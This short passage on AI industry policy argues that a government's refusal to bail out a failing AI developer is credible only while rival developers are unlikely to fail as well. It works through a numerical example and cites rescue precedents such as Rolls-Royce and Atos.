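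A government's refusal to rescue a developer is more believable when other developers could replace it, which is the reason David Sacks gave when he ruled out a federal bailout. Suppose a government values having at least one strong domestic AI developer at $100 billion, and saving a failing one would cost $30 billion. If the failing developer is the only strong one, the government will pay. If a comparable rival exists and has a 10 per cent chance of failing as well, the rescue is worth only $10 billion, and the government can refuse. If a crash raised the rival's chance of failure to 40 per cent, the rescue would be worth $40 billion, and the government would no longer refuse, just when most developers needed money.

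Even then, the government could buy the business without rescuing its shareholders, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce and France with Atos. A threat to dismiss the managers is harder to believe, because a government in the middle of a race may need them to finish the next model. Dewatripont and Maskin similarly argued that threatening entrepreneurs with prison is not very credible while the project still depends on them.
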